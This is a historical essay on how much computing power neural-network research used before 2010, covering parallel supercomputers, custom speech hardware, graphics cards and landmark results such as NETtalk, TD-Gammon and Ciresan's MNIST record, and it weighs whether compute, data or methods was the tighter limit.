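Some projects got far more computing when a sponsor saw a benefit. Moravec credits publicity for the generous support of computer chess, to which IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel contributed at various times. He estimates that Deep Blue's special chips were equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer in 1997, when mainstream AI programs had a few hundred MIPS. Samuel's checkers program and Tesauro's backgammon program used less computing, but their employer, IBM, also had spare machines and an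 interest in showing what computers could do.

Supercomputers were out of reach for most learning research because time on them was scarce and expensive. Nordhaus estimates that in the early 2000s an operation on an IBM supercomputer cost about 34 times as much as on a personal computer. Supercomputers were fast enough for the training runs of the period. Nordhaus gives the speed of the fastest machine in June 1993 as 59.7 billion FLOP per second. At full speed, it would have done the arithmetic for TD-Gammon's first network in about 70 seconds.

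Many researchers may also have seen little point in asking for more computing power. Moravec says AI stayed with slow computers mainly from necessity, but partly from habit and a belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, considered existing computers sufficient for human-level intelligence and thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. This is Moravec's side of an old disagreement, but it shows that low spending could reflect a choice, since researchers who shared McCarthy's view would have had little reason to spend a grant on a faster computer.

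Running time varied much less than the other factors. The runs in the table lasted from an hour to three weeks, while the largest used about three billion times as much training compute as the smallest, by Epoch AI's figures. With the much lower operation counts for Google's models, the ratio is still several million. No run in this record lasted six months, though some researchers could have run a workstation for that long.

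One possible reason is that they expected faster computers. If the speed available for a given price doubles every T months, a run that would take L months today, but starts after a wait of w months, finishes after

w + L × 2^(-w/T) months

Waiting for better hardware makes a run finish sooner only if L, the run's length on current hardware, is greater than T ÷ 0.693, where T is the doubling time of price-performance. Before 1980, that threshold was more than two and a half years. After 1980, when price-performance doubled every 13 months, it was about 19 months. A run of a few weeks was far shorter than either, so the prospect of better hardware cannot explain why runs were so short.

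A more likely reason is that researchers needed to train repeatedly to test designs and correct mistakes. A researcher who waits three weeks for a result can test about 17 designs in a year, and one who waits six months can test two. A mistake in the program or a badly chosen setting also wastes the whole run. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues did not even consider a network as complex as LeNet-5, partly because they expected training to take several weeks.

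A limit of a few weeks on training time also explains why training compute grew at close to the pace of hardware even though budgets changed so much. Once a run on one machine took as long as a researcher would wait, training compute could grow only as fast as machines got faster, unless the program could use more processors at once.

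## Parallel machines and graphics chips, and what larger runs achieved

Neural-network programs could use many processors at once from 1987, a year after backpropagation became widely known. Within five years, researchers had run backpropagation on about ten kinds of parallel computer, some thousands of times faster than the workstations used to train the best-known systems. Very few of these runs appear in Epoch AI's table.

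Most landmark systems were trained on a single machine with one processor. But a single machine could also contain hundreds or thousands of processors, so the usual description of training runs as single-machine doesn't indicate how much computing was available.

### Dividing the work

The Connection Machine had up to 65,536 simple processors. In *Network Learning on the Connection Machine*, Blelloch and Rosenberg (1987) used it to train NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, and gave each weight its own processor. Their program could handle networks with up to 16 million connections, at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2 supercomputer. Communication limited its speed, because the processors had to exchange results for every example.

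This approach also needs a network large enough to use all of the machine's processors. Their version of NETtalk had 13,826 connections, so about three quarters of a full-sized Connection Machine would have been idle. According to Pomerleau and colleagues, a Connection Machine with 16,384 processors took about eight minutes to train NETtalk, while Carnegie Mellon's ten-processor Warp took less than a minute.

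The faster Warp program divided the examples among the processors instead of the network. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, did the same on an experimental IBM supercomputer with 566 processors:

1. Each processor stored a copy of the whole network and its own share of the examples.
2. It calculated the weight changes for its examples without communicating.
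3. The processors added up their changes, so that each had the total.
4. Each processor applied the total to its copy of the weights.

The third step takes the most time. Witbrock and Zagha first connected the processors in a ring, with each passing numbers to its neighbour, so 512 processors needed about 512 steps per weight. They then used a tree, in which each partial sum covered twice as many processors after every step, so 512 processors needed only nine steps. The table gives the training speed for NETtalk in millions of connections per second, where each connection includes a forward and a backward pass.

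| Processors | Ring | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 | 112 |
| 128 | 222 | 415 |
| 256 | 180 | 753 |
| 512 | 84 | 1,231 |

With the ring, 512 processors were slower than 32. The last row is a test of speed only, because many of the processors were faulty and the results were wrong. The tree version, using the 356 processors that worked, reached 901 million connections per second, which is 3.8 × 10^9 FLOP per second, or about 53% of those processors' peak.

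To get this speed, the program updated the weights only once per pass through 12,022 examples. A program that updates them after every example can learn NETtalk in ten passes, which is about 120,000 updates. GF11 would make only ten updates in that many passes, and Witbrock and Zagha thought it unlikely that it could learn as much from them. Its speed in connections per second therefore overstates how much faster it would have learned. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that updating after every 512 examples would cut the speed of 512 processors to about 180 million connections per second.

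Small datasets made the problem worse. *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, by Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues, reported 40 million weight updates per second for a later model with 65,536 processors, a figure calculated from the 2.5 million measured on a machine with 4,096. The test network learned to clean up images of 64 characters, and the smaller machine already processed all 64 at once. The larger machine would have processed 1,024 at a time, so it could have reached 40 million updates per second only with a dataset 16 times as large.

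Programming these machines was also hard. GF11's processors couldn't divide, so Witbrock and Zagha had to look up each unit's output in a stored table. The result of an addition took 25 clock cycles to appear, and their first version of a routine usually ran at less than half the best possible speed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that they often had to rethink an algorithm for a massively parallel machine, not just translate it.

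### What researchers could use in 1988

DARPA commissioned a study of neural networks that ran from October 1987 to February 1988, with ADALINE's inventor Bernard Widrow as its director. The final report, by DARPA (1989), lists the speeds of computers that could simulate networks:

| Computer | Millions of connections per second |
|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT | 0.025 |
| VAX | 0.1 |
| Sun 3 workstation | 0.25 |
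| Warp, 10 processors | 10 |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 13 |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 50 |
| MX-1/16, experimental (projected) | 120 |

These figures count one multiplication and one addition per connection, so training speeds are several times lower. The fastest machine already in service was 2,000 times as fast as the personal computer, but according to the report, the complexity of programming massively parallel machines limited their use in research. Machines that cost less than $100,000 were, according to the same report, more widely available and much easier to program than more expensive ones.

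The panel learned of 77 applications of neural networks. Only four were in regular use, all on personal computers. Even the more ambitious applications needed little computing. A network that distinguished undersea mines from rocks by their sonar echoes had 60 inputs, 12 hidden units and two outputs, and trained for about 30,000 trials on 104 examples. This training comes to 1.4 × 10^8 FLOP, which would take 11 minutes at the training speed that Witbrock and Zagha list for a Sun 3 with a floating-point accelerator.

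DARPA's report says the applications' requirements were "well within" the capabilities of existing simulators. It also concludes that hardware was limiting the development of important applications, and warns that without better machines the field would "drift off into the wilderness". Both conclusions could be true if researchers only attempted problems that their computers could handle. But a survey of attempted projects can't show which problems researchers avoided, so the report's evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second.

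### Machines for speech

Speech researchers had a stronger case for faster machines, because an hour of recorded speech supplies hundreds of thousands of training examples. Before using GF11, Witbrock had worked at Carnegie Mellon on the preliminary problem of recognising spoken digits. His group's networks needed around 10,000 passes through the data, and a typical run took a week on a Convex C-1, a small supercomputer. If the Convex kept up the 1.8 million connections per second that it reached on NETtalk, each run used about 5 × 10^12 FLOP. No system before TD-Gammon in 1992 has a higher figure in Epoch AI's table.

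At the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, Nelson Morgan's speech group built its own parallel computer, the Ring Array Processor. Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues describe its boards in *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor*. Each board had four signal-processing chips and plugged into a Sun workstation. Each chip had a peak speed of 32 million FLOP per second. A system with 40 chips trained networks at up to 106 million connections per second, or roughly 5 × 10^8 FLOP per second.

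The Berkeley group divided the network among the processors, so the program could still update the weights after every example. This suited speech, where many examples are similar and updating only after a full pass through the data wastes much of the computation. The ring connecting the processors was fast enough to make this division practical. Larger networks spent a smaller share of their time on communication, because transfers grew with the number of units while arithmetic grew with the number of connections.

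Kohn and colleagues write that the machine allowed training studies that would have taken more than a century on a SPARCstation 2 workstation. At the 2 million FLOP per second they give for the workstation, a century comes to 6 × 10^15 FLOP, though this covers many runs. *Vector Microprocessors*, a set of slides on a chip the group designed later, describes the speech research as limited by the computing needed for training and reports that ICSI's researchers routinely ran individual "GFLOP-day jobs".

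A GFLOP-day is a day at 10^9 FLOP per second, or 8.6 × 10^13 FLOP. The 40-chip machine would have taken about two days to do that much computation. The highest pre-2000 figure in Epoch AI's table is LSTM's 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP, which is probably a thousand times too high. So routine work at one laboratory in the 1990s used more compute than any landmark system of the decade.

The group then moved to custom chips. *SPERT* (Asanovic, Beck and colleagues, 1992) describes the design of a single chip that would sit on a board inside a workstation and train networks at around 100 million connections per second, about as fast as the 40-chip machine. *SPERT-II* (Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues) describes the version the group eventually built. The group made more than 50 of these systems and distributed them to other neural-network researchers. The company Adaptive Solutions sold a similar chip and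 reported in 1991 that the chip learned NETtalk in six seconds, from 76,700 examples in total. At that rate, the 250,000 examples of the original run would take about 20 seconds instead of 2.7 days.

At Cambridge University, Tony Robinson trained recurrent networks for speech, initially on an array of 64 transputers, processors designed to be connected to one another. Training a recurrent network is harder to split across processors by example because each step depends on the one before, but a program can process many separate recordings at once. *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes a later recogniser for radio and television news, developed jointly with the Berkeley group, that included Robinson's networks.

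General-purpose processors soon overtook the special-purpose machines. The Ring Array Processor was about 100 times as fast as a 1989 workstation. If the speed available at a given price doubled every 13 months, as it did on average after 1980, a lead of that size would disappear in about seven years.

### A cluster of personal computers

By 2000, researchers could build a very fast training machine from ordinary parts. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards, 2000) describes a $150,913 cluster of 196 Pentium III processors. The cluster trained a network with 1.73 million weights to recognise printed Japanese characters, using nine million examples. Training averaged 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP per second, so one pass through the examples took less than ten minutes.

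Each Pentium sustained about 830 million FLOP per second, more than the whole 40-chip Berkeley machine of a decade earlier. It was also 14 times as fast as each of the newer Athlon processors that Yoshua Bengio's group used for its 2003 language model, mostly because of how the programs organised the arithmetic. Bengio's program updated the weights after every word, so it had to fetch them from memory each time. Aberdeen and his colleagues' program processed many examples together, so it could reuse each weight it fetched.

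At its average speed, the cluster could have performed AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 operations in 33 days, but communication between its machines would have made training take longer. Training updated AlexNet's 60 million weights after every 128 images, more than 800,000 times in all. Sending 60 million weight changes over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a common speed for office networks in 2000, takes about 19 seconds, so sending them for every update would have taken about half a year, not counting the arithmetic. AlexNet's two graphics chips sat in the same computer and exchanged data only at certain layers.

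### How far the landmark systems were from the limit

The next table compares the speeds of five landmark runs with those of parallel machines from about the same time. All speeds were achieved during training and are given in FLOP per second.

| Landmark run | Its speed | Faster machine | Its speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk, 1987 | 8.5 × 10^4 | Connection Machine, 16,384 processors | 1.1 × 10^7 | 130 |
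| Zip-code network, 1989 | 2.5 × 10^5 | GF11, 356 processors | 3.8 × 10^9 | 15,000 |
| TD-Gammon's first network, 1992 | 3.4 × 10^6 | Ring Array Processor, 40 chips | 5 × 10^8 | 150 |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 1.2 × 10^7 | Pentium III cluster, 2000 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 14,000 |
| Bengio's Associated Press model, 2003 | 2.3 × 10^9 | Pentium III cluster, 2000 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 70 |

A factor of 130 equals 14 years of progress at the pace of Moore's law, and a factor of 15,000 equals almost 28. The best available machines were therefore far ahead of the systems people remember, even if the estimates contain large errors.

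But the landmark systems could not have used all of this speed. TD-Gammon's first network had only 40 hidden units, one for each chip in the Berkeley machine, so communication would have taken most of the time. The zip-code network had only about 20 training images for each of GF11's working processors. The network's makers updated the weights after every image, 167,693 times in all, but updating them once per pass would have given only 23 updates in the same number of passes. Using the faster machines well would have required larger networks, more data or a different way of training.

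### Graphics chips

A graphics chip calculates the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. Each pixel needs the same short calculation, so designers gave the chip many simple arithmetic units working at the same time. This design also suits neural networks, which repeat the same calculation many times. Mass production for video games kept the chips' price low.

In 2005, Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard at Microsoft programmed a graphics card to train a fully connected network with two layers of weights. They argued that special hardware for machine learning usually failed because it was expensive, had poor software and quickly became obsolete, while every personal computer already had a graphics chip. The card trained the network a little over three times as fast as a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

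Graphics cards could not yet run ordinary programs. Programmers had to express calculations as drawing operations, for example by storing the weights as an image and having the card draw the results as another. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Simard did this for convolutional networks. They rearranged each convolution into a multiplication of two large tables of numbers, for which fast routines already existed. This rearrangement alone made training on an ordinary processor 2.4 to 3.0 times faster. With a graphics card, the total gain was 3.1 to 4.1 times. Most of the speed-up therefore came from the rearrangement, and using the card increased the speed by only about a further third.

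The gains were much larger after 2007, when the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, software for running general programs on its graphics cards. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford used it to train deep belief networks, which learn the structure of unlabelled data one layer at a time. Copying data to a card is slow, so they kept the weights on the card and sent the examples in large batches. Large networks trained up to 70 times as fast on the card as on a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. They also reported a speed-up of 5 to 15 times for sparse coding, another way of learning from unlabelled data.

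The factor of 70 probably overstates the graphics card's advantage. An Nvidia GTX 280 had a peak speed about 19 times that of a dual-core processor of the time, which peaked at roughly 50 billion FLOP per second. A larger speed-up suggests that the processor's program used a smaller share of its peak than the card's program did. In 2010 a team at Intel, which had an interest in the result, compared carefully optimised programs for 14 tasks and found that the same card was on average only 2.5 times as fast as a newer Intel processor.

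Epoch AI's figure for the Stanford networks, 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP, probably covers a single pass through a million examples, not the day-long run. The training method uses about ten operations per weight for each example, so one such pass would account for the figure. A full day at 33% utilisation would come to 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP and cost nearly $2 instead of a few cents. If the figure does cover the whole day, the card ran at about 1% of its peak.

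Graphics chips did not immediately produce record-setting runs. The table lists three systems that researchers in Bonn trained on graphics cards in November 2009, at 2.5 × 10^15 to 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP, all below its figure for Bengio's language model of 2000. In these years the cards mainly widened access to computing, since a student with a card costing a few hundred dollars could do in a day what had previously taken weeks or required a cluster.

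### More speech and larger networks

A faster machine is useful only if longer training or a larger network gives better results. Ellis and Morgan (1999), of the Berkeley group, tested this in *Size matters*. They trained networks to recognise the sounds in news broadcasts, varying the number of hidden units from 500 to 4,000 and the amount of training speech from about 9 to 74 hours. Each network took nine successive frames of speech as input and had one hidden layer and 54 outputs, one for each type of sound.

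Enlarging the network and the training set together consistently improved the results. For a given training time, the best ratio was around 25 training examples per weight. The largest networks had about 684,000 weights, assuming they used 13 numbers per frame as an earlier version did. With a frame every 16 milliseconds, 74 hours of speech contain 16.7 million training examples, or about 24 per weight in these networks.

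Training one of these largest networks would have taken about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per pass. If it needed eight passes, the total was about 4 × 10^14 FLOP, more than 100 times the trend line's value for 1999. Training would have taken ten or eleven days on a chip that processes 100 million connections per second during training. The group could hardly have run the experiment without special hardware.

Ellis and Morgan's ratio also implies that a faster machine would soon have run out of data. Training time is proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples, so if the two have to stay in proportion, each can grow only with the square root of the time. With a machine 100 times as fast, the group could have trained a network ten times as large on 740 hours of speech, but it did not have that much speech. Doubling both the network and the data also reduced errors by less for the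 largest systems than for smaller ones.

Combining different network designs also reduced speech recognition errors. Slides by Ellis (1998), in *ICSI Broadcast News*, compare Robinson's recurrent network, which got 33.2% of words wrong, with Berkeley networks that had 2,000 hidden units and were trained on 37 hours of speech. The best Berkeley network got 36.7% wrong. Another got 39.4% wrong alone, but combining it with the recurrent network reduced the error rate to 29.9%.

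### A billion words

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft studied how the amount of training text affects a simpler task, choosing the right word from a set of commonly confused ones, such as "principal" and "principle" or "then" and "than". People don't have to label the data for this task, because edited text already contains the correct word. Most earlier work on the task had used a million words or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, trained four methods on increasing amounts of text, and tested them on a separate million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

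All four methods kept improving up to a billion words, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in text. With a billion words, even the weakest method did better than the best one did with a million. Having the methods vote on the answer was more accurate than using the best single method with a million words, but less accurate with a billion.

Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their time and money between developing algorithms and collecting text. Their experiment needed more computing than earlier ones, but mainly to store and process the extra text. The four methods did little arithmetic per word, and two of them only had to count or remember examples. The habit of using small standard collections had held the field back on this task, since much more text was already available.

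### A record with plain backpropagation

In 2010, Dan Ciresan, Ueli Meier, Luca Maria Gambardella and Jürgen Schmidhuber, at the Swiss institute IDSIA, provided the clearest evidence for the value of computing power. They trained ordinary fully connected networks on MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits used for LeNet-5. The networks had no convolutions or pretraining, and learned by standard backpropagation with an update after every image. Before each pass, the program randomly rotated, stretched and distorted every training image, so no network trained on exactly the same image twice.

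| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |

The largest network made 35 errors on 10,000 test digits, a new record. It trained for 115 hours on a GTX 280 graphics card, which ran its forward and backward passes about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. On the ordinary processor, training would have taken roughly six months. The group reported that such networks got below 1% error after 20 to 30 passes through the training data, in less than two hours. At that pace, 115 hours allow well over 1,000 passes, which puts the training compute at about 5 × 10^15 FLOP. This is about 2,000 times the training compute of LeNet-5, which made 95 errors when trained without distorted images and 80 when trained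 with them.

Accuracy did not depend on size alone. A network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units trained for almost as long as the record-setting one but made 44 errors. The best earlier result was 39 errors, four more than the new record, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Compute, data or methods

Other MNIST results make the role of computing less clear. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and John Platt made 40 errors with a small convolutional network, also trained on distorted images, and 70 with their best fully connected network. The convolutional design builds in the fact that a feature can appear anywhere in an image, which a fully connected network has to learn from examples. Ciresan's group matched the accuracy of that design by using much more computing. Most of the progress since LeNet-5 had therefore been possible seven years earlier with better distortions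 and very little compute.

The distortions also turned 60,000 images into an almost unlimited supply, so longer training kept helping, as it did when TD-Gammon generated its own games. But they only work when a programmer knows which changes leave the answer the same, as slanting a "7" does. No such rule would have produced new sonar echoes or new patients.

Most datasets of the period were too small to justify much more computing. Widrow recommended about ten training examples for each weight, but the sonar network had 104 examples for more than 700 weights, and the zip-code network had fewer images than weights. Training these networks for longer would soon have stopped helping. The large collections of labelled photographs that later networks needed did not yet exist. ImageNet, the dataset used to train AlexNet, appeared only in 2009.

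Better methods could also save more time than a faster machine. Haffner, Waibel and colleagues (1988) sped up backpropagation for speech networks by updating the weights more often and making each adjustment as large as they safely could. Their network then learned to distinguish "b", "d" and "g" in less than a minute on an Alliant parallel computer. In an hour it learned all the Japanese consonants from 5,000 examples, and got 96.7% right on new ones. GF11, by contrast, needed less frequent updates to run at full speed.

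Training methods especially limited networks with many layers. In 2006, many researchers thought that backpropagation alone could not train these networks well, and Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto proposed first training them one layer at a time. Ciresan's result showed that, at least for digits, this first step was unnecessary with enough computing and enough varied examples. Researchers with slower machines could not easily have found this out, because the two hours of training needed to get below 1% error would have taken more than three days on an ordinary processor. A researcher who stopped after an afternoon could reasonably have concluded that the method had failed.

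The evidence that compute was the tighter limit is therefore strongest in speech, where datasets had millions of examples and the Berkeley researchers built hardware because the lack of it was holding up their experiments. Where labelled datasets were small, data was the tighter limit. For Banko and Brill's task, researchers had not used all the available text, and using it took little arithmetic. Faster machines before 2010 would have helped some groups a great deal, but many of the landmark systems would have been much the same.
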